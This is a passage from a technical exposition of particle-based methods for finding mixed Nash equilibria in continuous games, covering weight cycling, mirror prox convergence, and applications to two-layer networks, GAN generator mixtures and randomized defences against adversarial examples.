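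The derivative of the total payoff with respect to $x_i$ is $a_i\nabla g(x_i)$, and the position step divides this by $a_i$ so that light particles move as fast as heavy ones. Otherwise a particle that had lost most of its weight would almost stop moving, and would be in the wrong place if the opponent's strategy later made it useful.

### Travelling, or vanishing and growing back

For a large cloud and small steps, the x-player's distribution changes according to

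$$\partial_t\mu=\gamma\,\nabla\!\cdot(\mu\nabla g)-\alpha\,\mu\,(g-F),$$

where $F$ is the current expected payoff, $\gamma$ is the speed of movement and $\alpha$ the speed of the weight changes, so that $\sigma/\eta=\gamma/\alpha$. The first term carries probability downhill. The second removes probability wherever $g$ is above its average and adds it wherever $g$ is below, and the total stays at 1 because the gains and losses cancel.

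The method is named after the Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao distance between distributions, which allows mass both to move and to grow or shrink. A path from one distribution to another has a velocity $v$ and a growth rate $r$ for the mass at each point and time. The squared distance is the smallest integral of $\tfrac{\eta}{2\sigma}|v|^2+\tfrac12r^2$ over mass and time among all such paths. If the opponent's strategy stays fixed, each player's dynamics is steepest descent with respect to this distance.

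Destroying a unit of mass in one place and growing it again in another has cost 4, however far apart the places are. Moving it a distance $d$ has cost $4-4\cos\!\big(\tfrac d2\sqrt{\eta/\sigma}\big)$, which is less than 4 as long as $d<\pi\sqrt{\sigma/\eta}$. Wang and Chizat used $\eta=0.04$ and $\sigma=0.001$ on a circle of circumference 1, which gives a threshold of 0.497. Points on that circle are at most 0.5 apart, so moving has the lower cost for almost any distance. Raising $\eta$ or lowering $\sigma$ reduces the threshold, which favours destroying and regrowing mass over moving it.

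The algorithm is more limited than the distance. It can only multiply weights, so probability can grow only where a particle already is.

### Where the weight update comes from

The weight step on its own is much older than the particle methods. For games with a payoff table it is the multiplicative weights update, a case of a general method called mirror descent. Hsieh and colleagues extended it to continuous strategy sets. Their x-player replaces its distribution $\mu$ with the distribution $\mu'$ that minimises

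$$\eta\int g\,d\mu'+\mathrm{KL}(\mu'\,\|\,\mu),$$

which trades a lower payoff against staying close to $\mu$ in relative entropy. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log(\mu'/\mu)=-\eta g+\text{const}$, so $\mu'$ is proportional to $\mu\,e^{-\eta g}$. If $\mu$ is a weighted list of particles, this is exactly the weight step above.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that the average of the distributions over $T$ steps approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Mirror prox, which adds a trial step as extragradient does, achieves a rate of $1/T$ with a constant step size. With noisy gradients, both methods achieve only $1/\sqrt T$.

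Their constants contain the relative entropy of the equilibrium with respect to the starting distribution. This is infinite if the equilibrium uses a few points and the start is spread over a continuous set, as it would be in the circle game. We can avoid this by comparing the averages with slightly blurred strategies. For a smooth payoff, a blur of width $w$ changes the payoff by about $w^2$ and makes the relative entropy finite, of order $\log(1/w)$, so the same rates hold up to a logarithmic factor.

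A computer can't store a general density, so Hsieh and colleagues sample from it with noisy gradient steps, much as PAPAL does. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues move the weighted particles instead of sampling.

### Why the weights spiral outward

In the circle game, if the x-player's particles are at $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac78$ and the y-player's are at $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac58$, the slope of the payoff is zero at all four pairs. No particle moves, whatever the weights are, so only the weights can change. If $p$ is the weight on $x=\tfrac38$ and $q$ the weight on $y=\tfrac58$, the expected payoff is $2(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which is matching pennies with the stakes doubled.

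The weight updates are simplest in terms of log-odds, $u=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $v=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$:

$$u\leftarrow u-4\eta\tanh\tfrac v2,\qquad v\leftarrow v+4\eta\tanh\tfrac u2.$$

The equilibrium is $u=v=0$. The relative entropy of the equilibrium from the current weights is

$$H=\ln\cosh\tfrac u2+\ln\cosh\tfrac v2,$$

and its gradient is $\tfrac12(\tanh\tfrac u2,\tanh\tfrac v2)$. The step is perpendicular to this gradient, so it runs along the tangent to a contour of $H$. Since $H$ is strictly convex, a tangent leaves the region that the contour encloses, and $H$ rises at every step. With infinitely small steps the weights would stay on one contour and circle forever.

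Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the weights' distance from it, measured in log-odds, by $\sqrt{1+4\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.04$, the weights circle the equilibrium once in about 79 steps and double their distance from it in about 217. Smaller steps slow this spiral, but the weights still move away from the equilibrium.

The same thing happens in any finite zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that the relative entropy from such an equilibrium never falls, even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) independently proves that the smallest weight converges to zero. This is because $H$ grows at each step by at least a multiple of the variance of the payoffs among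 a player's strategies. If $H$ stayed bounded, the weights would stay in a region away from both the equilibrium and the boundary, where this variance has a positive minimum, so $H$ would grow without limit, which is a contradiction.

In the circle game the error is $4|p-\tfrac12|+4|q-\tfrac12|$, so it is at least about 2 when one weight is nearly zero. Moving the particles doesn't reduce it, because each particle stays at the bottom of its valley or the top of its peak however uneven the opponent's weights become. Cheung shows that if the steps are small enough and the game has a unique equilibrium that uses every strategy, at least two weights repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and then recover to a fixed level.

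### Taking the gradient at the new point

The remedy follows from the same tangent argument. If each player could step from the old point using the gradient at the *new* point, the old point would lie on the tangent to the contour through the new one, so by the same convexity $H$ would fall.

Wang and Chizat build this into a method for positions and weights together, the conic particle proximal point method. ("Conic" refers to a geometry in which weights change by multiplication and positions by addition.) The new particles are the equilibrium of a small game around the old ones, which are marked with a superscript $k$:

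$$\min_{a,x}\max_{b,y}\ \sum_{i,j}a_ib_jf(x_i,y_j)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(a\|a^k)}{\eta}+\sum_i\frac{a_i^k|x_i-x_i^k|^2}{2\sigma}-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(b\|b^k)}{\eta}-\sum_j\frac{b_j^k|y_j-y_j^k|^2}{2\sigma}.$$

The penalties keep both players close to where they were. For small enough step sizes they also make the small game convex-concave near the old particles, with an equilibrium there. Finding it exactly at every step would be expensive, so in practice Wang and Chizat approximate it with a trial step. This is conic particle mirror prox:

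```
input: payoff f, step sizes eta (weights) and sigma (positions)
start: positions x[i], y[j]; weights a[i] = 1/n, b[j] = 1/m

repeat T times:

    # trial step, with gradients at the current particles
    for each i:
        a1[i] = a[i] * exp(-eta * sum_j b[j] * f(x[i], y[j]))
        x1[i] = x[i] - sigma * sum_j b[j] * grad_x f(x[i], y[j])
    for each j:
        b1[j] = b[j] * exp(+eta * sum_i a[i] * f(x[i], y[j]))
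        y1[j] = y[j] + sigma * sum_i a[i] * grad_y f(x[i], y[j])
    divide a1 by its sum, and b1 by its sum

    # actual step: from the OLD particles, with gradients at the trial ones
    for each i:
        a2[i] = a[i] * exp(-eta * sum_j b1[j] * f(x1[i], y1[j]))
        x2[i] = x[i] - sigma * (a1[i]/a[i]) * sum_j b1[j] * grad_x f(x1[i], y1[j])
    for each j:
        b2[j] = b[j] * exp(+eta * sum_i a1[i] * f(x1[i], y1[j]))
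        y2[j] = y[j] + sigma * (b1[j]/b[j]) * sum_i a1[i] * grad_y f(x1[i], y1[j])
    divide a2 by its sum, and b2 by its sum

    x, a, y, b = x2, a2, y2, b2

return x, a, y, b
```

Stopping after the trial step gives the explicit method. The actual step has to start from the old particles. Wang and Chizat's listing starts it from the trial particles, which contradicts their formula and would amount to two explicit steps in a row. The ratios `a1[i]/a[i]` and `b1[j]/b[j]` come from their formula and stay close to 1 when $\eta$ is small. Each step takes about twice as much computation as an explicit one. Repeating the second half would bring the result closer to the exact proximal point, but one trial step already matches it up to third-order terms in the step sizes.

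Near the equilibrium of the circle game, the log-odds of the weights follow extragradient on $xy$ with step size $2\eta$. Each step reduces the distance to the equilibrium by a fraction of order $\eta^2$, so reaching 1% of the initial distance takes about 1,440 steps at $\eta=0.04$, 5,760 at $\eta=0.02$ and 33 at $\eta=0.35$. The positions converge much faster, with errors that shrink by about 13% a step at $\sigma=0.001$, so the weights determine the running time.

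A variant saves computation by evaluating only one new gradient per step. Each player estimates the next payoffs as twice the current ones minus the previous ones. For payoff tables this is optimistic multiplicative weights, which Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) analyse in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* The method's last iterate converges, but slowly if the equilibrium gives some strategy a small weight. In a 2×2 game whose equilibrium weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for both players, it converged much more slowly than in one with equal weights. This happens because $H$ is nearly flat in the direction of the step when a weight is close to zero, so each step reduces $H$ very little. If $\delta$ is the smallest equilibrium weight, the worst-case rate per step is of order $e^{-1/\delta}$, up to constants in the exponent.

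In 2×2 games, the best iterate among the first $T$ has a Nikaido-Isoda error of order $1/\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, whatever the equilibrium weights are. In some of these games, every iterate stays far from the equilibrium for a long time even though the best of them has a small error. Someone who needs only a strategy with a guarantee can therefore stop much earlier than someone who wants the equilibrium weights.

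### What averaging guarantees

The explicit method spirals, but its average over time can still be a good strategy. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove this in the mean-field limit, for smooth payoffs on compact sets without edges, such as circles and spheres. If the starting distributions have densities bounded below by a positive constant, then for any $\varepsilon>0$, the distributions averaged up to time $t_0=1/\sqrt{\alpha\gamma}$ have an error of at most $\varepsilon$ when $\gamma/\alpha$ is small enough.

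Both the time and the condition come from balancing two errors. If the particles didn't move, the averaged error would fall like $1/(\alpha t)$, up to a logarithm, as it does for mirror descent. Movement adds an error of up to about $\gamma t$, because particles can travel about that far by time $t$. The sum $1/(\alpha t)+\gamma t$ is smallest at $t=1/\sqrt{\alpha\gamma}$, where both terms equal $\sqrt{\gamma/\alpha}$. An error of 0.01 therefore requires $\gamma$ to be about 10,000 times smaller than $\alpha$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

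So the proof treats the particles' movement as a source of error, although larger values of $\gamma/\alpha$ work better in experiments. The guarantee also holds only at a single time and does not cover longer runs at the same settings. The initial particles must cover the whole strategy set, so the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

Averaging also keeps its memory problem, because with moving particles the average over $T$ steps consists of $(n+m)T$ atoms.

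### Convergence from a close start

Wang and Chizat's theorem concerns the last iterate, which needs no extra storage. They assume that both strategy sets are tori and that the second derivatives of the payoff change at a bounded rate. As in their bound on the error, they also assume that the equilibrium is unique and uses finitely many strategies, and that the averaged payoffs $g$ and $h$ equal the value only at those strategies and curve away from it there.

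Under these assumptions, for small enough step sizes whose ratio stays within fixed bounds, there are positive constants $r_0$, $\kappa$ and $C$ such that if the initial error is at most $r_0$, the error after $k$ proximal point steps is at most

$$C(1-\kappa)^k.$$

The squared Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao distance to the equilibrium also shrinks exponentially. The limit is the exact equilibrium, without the blurring caused by a positive temperature. The result allows the players to have more particles than the equilibrium needs.

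The circle game satisfies all these conditions, since its equilibrium is unique and its averaged payoffs are zero only at the support points, where their curvature is $\pm16\pi^2$. For a new game, one can usually check the conditions on $g$ and $h$ only after finding an equilibrium, by plotting the two functions or computing their curvature at its support points.

The proof is easiest to follow when each player has exactly as many particles as the equilibrium has strategies. It tracks the quantity

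$$V=\mathrm{KL}(a^*\|a)+\frac{\eta}{2\sigma}\sum_ia_i|x_i-x_i^*|^2+(\text{the same for the y-player}),$$

which is zero only at the equilibrium. Positions and weights shrink for different reasons.

- Each particle sits in a curved valley or on a curved peak. A position error therefore costs its player payoff, and this reduces the position part of $V$ by a fraction of order $\eta$ at each step.
- The payoff is linear in the weights, so there is no curvature to help. But because the equilibrium is unique, wrong weights produce a gradient at least proportional to the mistake, and the step is at least $\eta$ times that gradient. A proximal step reduces $V$ by about the square of its own length, which is a fraction of order $\eta^2$.
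- The remaining terms are of order $\eta V^{3/2}$. They are negligible only when $V$ is small compared with $\eta^2$, which is why the start has to be close.

With surplus particles, the proof groups the particles around each equilibrium strategy and follows each group's total weight, mean position and spread. The weight of particles outside these groups keeps shrinking because they do strictly worse. Wang and Chizat's proof for mirror prox covers only the case where the particles match the support exactly, but in their experiments mirror prox behaved the same way with surplus particles.

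The overall rate $\kappa$ is of order $\eta^2$. One unit of time takes $1/\eta$ steps, so the guaranteed progress per unit of time is of order $\eta$ and vanishes as $\eta\to0$. The theorem therefore does not carry over to the continuous flow. It cannot carry over in the circle game, where the flow circles instead of converging.

### The warm-up phase

The proof requires the starting error $r_0$ to be at most of order $\eta^{17/4}$, which for $\eta=0.04$ is about one in a million if the constant is 1. Wang and Chizat propose reaching this error with a warm-up phase that scatters many particles over the strategy sets, keeps them still by setting $\sigma=0$, updates only the weights, and averages the weights over time. This average approaches an equilibrium among the fixed positions from any start with positive weights. If the particles are dense enough, the result is close enough to the true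 equilibrium for the joint method to take over.

The warm-up provides the global search that the local theorem lacks, but it needs the grid that particles were meant to avoid. In the circle game, a grid that misses the support points by half a spacing needs about 6,000 points per player to reduce the error to one in a million. Each evaluation then requires 36 million payoffs, which is feasible, but in ten dimensions the same spacing would require about $10^{38}$ points per player.

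The bound probably requires far more particles than a typical game needs. In the circle game, the x-player needs a particle in each of two valleys and the y-player needs one on each of two peaks. If a particle with a random starting point is equally likely to end up in either of its player's two places, the chance that 15 particles per player leave any of these four places empty is about 1 in 8,000. Once there is a particle in each of the right places, changing the weights can correct the proportions. But nobody has proved that the joint method converges from such starts in general.

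Some minimisation methods explore without a grid. *Fast Spawn&Prune (FS&P)* (2026) notes that moving and reweighting particles may stop short of the minimum because the particles explore too little. It adds a process in which particles are born and die, and proves global convergence. The proof is for one player, whose objective measures progress, and a game has no such objective.

One can also add noise to the positions and an entropy term to the payoff while keeping the weight updates. Lazić and colleagues tried to analyse the many-particle limit of this combination, also for minimisation, but left it for later work. On a bounded set, the noise can push particles outside, and on an unbounded set, the entropy term makes the weights' growth rate unbounded.

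### Polynomial games on spheres

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared the joint method with its parts on random games. Each player chooses a vector of length 1 with up to 32 coordinates. One of the two payoffs is

$$f(x,y)=x^\top A_0x+x^\top A_1y+y^\top A_2y+y^\top A_3x^2+a_0^\top x+a_1^\top y,$$

where $x^2$ is the vector of squared coordinates and all entries of the matrices and vectors are standard normal draws. The other payoff drops the $x^2$ term and replaces $A_0$ and $A_2$ with $A_0^\top A_0$ and $A_2^\top A_2$. Each player had 50 or 100 particles. After 30,000 steps the authors estimated the Nikaido-Isoda error and averaged it over 20 runs.

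The joint method consistently had the lowest error. The weights-only method fell far behind it in high dimensions, where Langevin descent-ascent also did better.

Changing only the weights fails because the particles are in the wrong places, not because there are too few of them. In both games the players affect each other only through $d$ averages in $d$ dimensions, so by the counting argument of Stein and colleagues each player has an equilibrium strategy with at most $d+1$ points, or 33 in the largest games. Fifty well-placed particles are therefore enough. On a circle, the nearest of 100 random points is typically about 2 degrees from a given target. With 32 coordinates it is more than 60 degrees away, and changing the weights can't make up for that distance.

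The joint method in this experiment differs from the one in the averaging theorem. To save memory, it averages the weights over time but uses only the final positions, and no theorem covers this combination. The payoffs are also fairly easy, because each player's own problem is quadratic, so the results give little evidence about payoffs with many local optima.

### The random circle game

Wang and Chizat tested conic particle mirror prox on a random payoff on the circle, a sum of waves $\cos(2\pi kx+2\pi ly+\text{phase})$ with $k$ and $l$ between −3 and 3 and random amplitudes. The x-player's mixed strategy affects the y-player only through the averages of six functions, the sines and cosines of three frequencies, so the equilibrium needs at most seven points per player. With 15 particles per player, $\eta=0.04$ and $\sigma=0.001$, each player's particles settled on three points, and both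 the error and $V$ fell exponentially over 400 steps.

Here the joint method converged faster than the theorem predicts, at a rate proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. The explicit method, which has no trial step, also converged exponentially. In the circle game of the earlier sections, by contrast, the explicit method didn't converge, and mirror prox converged at a rate proportional to $\eta^2$.

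*Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games* (Wang and Chizat, 2023) explains the difference. Near an equilibrium, a game has an interaction part, which rotates the strategies, and a part from each player's own curvature, which pulls them inward. Curvature in only some directions is enough if every rotation passes through one of them, because the pull then acts on every rotation. In the paper's simplest example, the payoff is $x^\top Py+\tfrac\alpha2x_1^2$, which has curvature in a single coordinate of one player. Gradient descent-ascent with small steps still converges for a random matrix $P$.

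In the particle game, the payoff is linear in each player's weights but curved in the particles' positions. If the positions adjust quickly compared with the weights, each x-particle moves to its new local minimum when the y-player changes its weights $b$. The payoff as a function of $b$ is then a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave, which is what a maximising player needs for its gradient steps to settle. Similarly, the y-particles move to their new local maxima when the x-player changes its weights, which makes the payoff convex in those weights.

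This works only if the valley bottoms move when the opponent's weights change. At equilibrium, the slope at each x-particle averages to zero over the y-particles. In a random game, the slope against each single y-particle is usually not zero, so changing the weights moves the valley bottoms. In the circle game these single slopes are all zero, so the valley bottoms stay where they are, the payoff remains linear in the weights, and the weights cycle as they would if the particles were fixed.

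The explicit step adds an outward push of order $\eta^2$, while the curvature adds an inward pull of order $\eta$. The explicit method therefore converges exactly when this pull exists and $\eta$ is small enough. Mirror prox turns the push into a second inward pull, so it converges with or without the curvature's pull. Updating the players in turn rather than simultaneously removes the push at this order but adds no pull, so this variant would still cycle in the circle game.

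The pull can also make moving particles converge faster than fixed ones that are already at the equilibrium positions. In a random game, Wang and Chizat fixed the particles at the exact equilibrium strategies and used mirror prox to update only the weights. This converged at a rate proportional to $\eta^2$. The joint method, which also had to find the positions, converged at a rate proportional to $\eta$ and was faster for most of the step sizes they tried. The gain disappears if the particles move too slowly, because for small $\sigma/\eta$ the pull shrinks at least as fast as $(\sigma/\eta)^2$.

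## Using particle methods to train neural networks

In the test games so far, a particle was a point with at most 32 coordinates. Neural networks fit the same framework in two ways. A particle can be a single neuron, in which case the mixture is one ordinary, deterministic network. Or a particle can be a complete network, in which case the player draws one of several networks at random each time it plays. A hundred neurons take almost no compute, but complete networks have millions of parameters, and the largest mixtures in the experiments below have five networks per player.

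### A network as a mixture of neurons

A two-layer network adds up the outputs of its neurons. For an input $z$, a neuron with parameters $\theta$ outputs $\phi(\theta\cdot z)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function called the activation. A common choice is ReLU, $\phi(s)=\max(0,s)$. Some neurons count positively and others negatively, so the network computes

$$N(z)=\sum_j b_j\,s_j\,\phi(\theta_j\cdot z),\qquad s_j=\pm1,\quad b_j\ge0.$$

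With ReLU or a power of it, stretching $\theta_j$ has the same effect as increasing $b_j$, so we can take every $\theta_j$ to have length 1. If the weights $b_j$ also add up to 1, they form a probability distribution over neurons, and $N(z)$ is the average output of a neuron drawn from it. The network computes this average exactly, without sampling.

Suppose the network classifies data points $z_1,\dots,z_N$ with labels $c_i=\pm1$ by the sign of $N(z)$. The margin at $z_i$ is $c_iN(z_i)$, which is positive if the classification is right. Maximum-margin classification means choosing the network whose smallest margin is as large as possible. The weights must add up to a fixed number, since otherwise scaling up the output could increase the margins.

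The smallest of $N$ numbers is also their smallest weighted average, so we can replace the minimum over data points with a minimum over probabilities $a_i$:

$$\max_{b,\theta,s}\ \min_a\ \sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,f\big(i,(\theta_j,s_j)\big),\qquad f\big(i,(\theta,s)\big)=c_i\,s\,\phi(\theta\cdot z_i).$$

This is a zero-sum game in which the x-player picks a data point and the y-player picks a neuron and its sign. Training the network means finding the y-player's equilibrium strategy.

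The smallest example has two inputs on a line, $z=1$ with label $+$ and $z=-1$ with label $-$. With ReLU, the only useful neurons are $\phi(z)$ counted positively and $\phi(-z)$ counted negatively, and their payoffs are:

| | $+\phi(z)$ | $-\phi(-z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z=1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $z=-1$ | 0 | 1 |

Either neuron alone has a margin of 0 at one of the points. An equal mixture of the two is the function $\tfrac12\phi(z)-\tfrac12\phi(-z)=z/2$, which has a margin of $\tfrac12$ at both points.

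Wang and Chizat solved a larger version with conic particle mirror prox, the method from the previous section that moves and reweights particles with a trial step. They used five data points in the plane, two positive and three negative, and 100 neurons, half with each sign. Each neuron had three parameters, the last multiplying a constant input. The data points couldn't move, so the x-player only changed their weights.

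With the activation $\max(0,s)^3$, the Nikaido-Isoda error fell exponentially to zero and the network classified all five points correctly. Most of the 100 neurons were unnecessary. The network affects the x-player only through its five margins, so by the counting argument of Stein and colleagues, some equilibrium uses at most six neurons. The x-player's weights show which data points matter. One positive point, far from the others, ended with a weight close to zero, and removing it would leave the network unchanged.

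With plain ReLU, the error first fell exponentially but then hovered around $10^{-3}$, even with many more neurons. With $\max(0,s)^2$, it went to zero in every run. The ReLU error probably stalled because the best neuron can sit exactly at a kink, where $\theta\cdot z_i=0$ for some data point. The slope there jumps from positive to negative instead of shrinking to zero, so updates with a fixed step size keep overshooting the best position. Wang and Chizat's convergence theorem requires smoother payoffs than either of these activations gives. It doesn't cover the cubed activation either, because one player has a finite strategy set and the equilibrium may not be unique.

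### Letting the x-player move the data

In robust classification, the network must classify each data point correctly even when an adversary shifts it by up to $r$. The x-player now picks a data point and a displacement $u$ with $|u|\le r$, and the payoff becomes $c_i\,s\,\phi(\theta\cdot(z_i+u))$. These strategies fill five discs, so the x-player needs particles that move.

Wang and Chizat gave the adversary ten particles per data point and moved any particle that left its disc back to the nearest point in the disc. With the same data, 100 neurons, and a disc radius of 0.2 or 0.3, the error again fell exponentially to zero, and the network classified every point of every disc correctly. The adversary's particles gathered where the discs come closest to the boundary between the classes. The network and the adversary learned simultaneously, whereas ordinary adversarial training computes a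 new attack before each update of the network.

Wang and Chizat set out to solve a slightly different problem from this game. In that problem, the adversary can move the data points but not change their weights, so the network maximises the average margin under attack. In the game they solve, the adversary can also shift weight between data points, so the network maximises the smallest margin. A single mislabelled data point could then dominate the result.

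The method's theory also doesn't cover the projection back into the disc, because it assumes strategy sets without boundaries. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) makes this objection to earlier particle methods, whose guarantees don't cover an attacker confined to a bounded region. Five points in the plane are too few to show whether this gap matters in practice. The approach is also limited to two-layer networks, because the output of a deeper network is not linear in the distribution of the neurons in the earlier layers, so the game is no longer bilinear.

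### Mixtures of generators

In a generative adversarial network, the generator network $G_x$ turns random noise $\varepsilon$ into an image, and the discriminator network $D_y$ gives each image a score. In the version known as the Wasserstein GAN, the payoff is the average score of real images minus the average score of generated ones:

$$f(x,y)=\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\big[D_y(\text{image})\big]-\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[D_y(G_x(\varepsilon))\big].$$

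The generator minimises this payoff and the discriminator maximises it. The training procedure keeps the discriminator's weights within fixed limits, because otherwise the discriminator could raise the payoff just by scaling up its scores.

When the generator plays a mixed strategy, each image comes from one of several generators, drawn at random. The discriminator doesn't need to randomise. The payoff is linear in its scores, so averaging the scores of several discriminators gives the same expected payoff as drawing one of them at random. A mixture of discriminators is therefore equivalent to one larger discriminator, just as a mixture of neurons is one network.

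Using several generators can help when the data fall into separate clusters. A generator is a continuous function of its input noise, so a single generator that covers two distant clusters must also produce some images in between. With two generators, each can cover one cluster.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested this with their method that changes both positions and weights. They first used points in the plane drawn from eight Gaussian clusters, and compared one generator and one discriminator with mixtures of three of each and five of each. A single-layer generator is too simple to fit all eight clusters alone. With generators of this kind, the mixtures converged in fewer generator updates, and each generator specialised in some of the clusters. With four-layer generators, one generator could fit the data by itself, and the mixtures did about equally well.

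They also trained up to five generators and two discriminators on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They replaced the plain gradient steps with a version of the Adam optimiser that includes a trial step, and searched over learning rates. The largest mixture trained about as fast as a single generator and discriminator. Updating the mixture weights as well as the networks' parameters worked slightly better than updating the parameters alone. Each generator again specialised, this time in certain kinds of image, so the mixture sorted the images without labels. However, it required storing five generators and did not produce clearly better pictures.

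These experiments date from 2020. Image generation has since moved largely to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in small steps. Training a diffusion model minimises a single loss, so there is no equilibrium to find. Some image models still use adversarial losses, usually with a single generator. Much of the later work on particle methods for games has been theoretical, like the results on convergence and cycling in the two previous sections.

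### Classifiers drawn at random

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In the corresponding game, the x-player (the defender) chooses a classifier and the y-player (the attacker) moves every input by up to some distance. The payoff is the share of inputs that the classifier then mislabels, called the adversarial risk. If the defender randomises, it draws a classifier for each input, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not which classifier was drawn.

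The payoff is discontinuous because a tiny change to the input can change the classifier's answer, so Glicksberg's theorem for continuous payoffs doesn't apply. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the min-max and max-min are still equal if both players can randomise. The proof relies on the payoff taking the value that favours the attacker at each jump. The game therefore always has approximate mixed equilibria.

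In their example, half of the inputs are at 0 with label $-$, a quarter are at $-1$ and a quarter are at 1, both with label $+$. The attacker can move an input by up to 1. One classifier predicts $+$ only to the left of $-\tfrac12$, and the other only to the right of $\tfrac12$. Each has an adversarial risk of 1 on its own, because the attacker can move the inputs at 0 to the side where the classifier predicts $+$, and the others to 0, where it predicts $-$. If the defender picks one of the two classifiers with a fair coin toss, the attacker has to guess a side for the inputs at 0 and fails on them half of the time, so the risk falls to $\tfrac34$.

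But a classifier that always answers $-$ has a risk of only $\tfrac12$. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that when there are two classes, for every random classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers $+$ to $z$.

1. For a number $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers $+$ when $h(z)>t$.
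2. To fool the random classifier on an input with label $-$, the attacker moves it to where $h$ is largest. If the largest value within reach is $H$, the attack succeeds with probability $H$.
3. The deterministic classifier gets this input wrong if $t<H$, which is true for a fraction $H$ of all thresholds. The same argument works for inputs with label $+$.
4. For a finite mixture, the random classifier's risk is therefore the average risk over all thresholds, and the best threshold does at least as well as the average.

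In the example, thresholds below $\tfrac12$ give a classifier that outputs $+$ on both sides, with risk 1. Higher thresholds give a classifier that always outputs $-$, with risk $\tfrac12$. The average risk is $\tfrac34$.

With two classes, randomising therefore helps only if the defender can't use the threshold classifier. That classifier may need too much computation, for instance, because it runs every network in the mixture on every input, while a random classifier runs only one.

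### How much a mixture can gain

Mixing classifiers helps on inputs where the attacker can fool several of them separately but not all at once. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define the matching penny gap at an input as the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that it can fool with a single change to the input. The risk of the mixture equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. In the example above, the gap is $\tfrac12$ for the half of the inputs at 0 and zero for the rest, so the risk is $1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$.

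Suppose we mix two networks, using the first with probability $p$. If the attacker can fool either network but not both at once on some input, it attacks the one more likely to be used and succeeds with probability $\max(p,1-p)$. On every other input, its success probability is linear in $p$. The total risk is therefore linear in $p$ except for a possible bend at $p=\tfrac12$, so its minimum is at 0, $\tfrac12$ or 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that $p=\tfrac12$ is the unique best choice if the share of inputs where the attacker can fool either network but not both exceeds the difference between the two networks' risks. Otherwise, one of the networks alone is at least as good as any mixture. They also showed that mixing $M$ networks can reduce the risk of the best one by at most a factor of $M$.

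With three or more classes, randomising can help even a defender who can use any deterministic classifier. Suppose three inputs have different labels, each input makes up a third of the data, and the attacker can move any two of them to a common point but not all three (for example, the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides 1.9 times the attacker's reach). A deterministic classifier gives one answer at each common point, so it can protect at most one input of each pair. It therefore protects at most one of the three, and its risk is at least $\tfrac23$. A random classifier can toss a coin between the two possible labels at each common point and answer correctly elsewhere. Moving an input to a common point then causes an error with probability $\tfrac12$, so the risk is $\tfrac12$.

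With two classes this triangle can't arise, because two of the three inputs would have the same label and wouldn't conflict. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, identify three conditions that data must meet for randomising to help, and construct several data sets where it reduces the best possible risk significantly. Their analysis covers data made up of separate points, and doesn't show how often photographs meet the conditions.

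The gain also depends on the attacker having only one try. In the triangle example, an attacker who can repeat an attack ten times, with a new draw each time, succeeds at least once with probability 99.9%. The deterministic classifier protects a third of the inputs however often the attacker tries. Randomising is therefore more useful for reducing the long-run error rate than for preventing errors when a single one is enough to cause harm. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues studied attackers who try repeatedly.

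### Results on images

An early defence of this kind, which drew one of two networks with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, failed. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proposed it, arguing that the game has no pure equilibrium and that a simple mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) then showed that standard attacks can fail to find a successful change to the input when one exists, and proved this for linear classifiers. Under an attack designed for mixtures, randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single network trained on adversarial examples. The weak search for the best reply had made a poor strategy look good, as can also happen when estimating the Nikaido-Isoda error.

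Dbouk and Shanbhag's theory explains why this defence didn't work. An attacker could fool the second network on every input, so mixing could help only if the first network's risk was at least one half, but its risk was lower.

Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. At each step they updated a randomly chosen network on attacks against the current mixture, and they occasionally updated the mixture's probabilities. The mixtures' accuracy under attack was a little over one percentage point higher than a single network's, and their accuracy on unaltered images was no lower. The researchers kept the better of two runs for each setting and describe the evidence as preliminary.

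Dbouk and Shanbhag obtained a larger gain with a method called BARRE, which adds networks one at a time. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, after which the method recomputes the probabilities. They compared it with other ways to use ResNet-18 networks under the same limit on the attacker:

| Defence | Networks run per image | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
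|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 80.96% | 48.72% |
| Four trained separately, one drawn | 1 | 80.99% | 51.43% |
| Four trained with BARRE, one drawn | 1 | 83.54% | 52.13% |
| Four run together (MRBoost) | 4 | 85.07% | 52.15% |

Drawing one of the four networks at random gave the same accuracy under attack as running all four, with a quarter of the computation per image. So the main benefit of randomising here was speed. Of the 3.4 points gained over a single network, 2.7 came from just training four networks separately.

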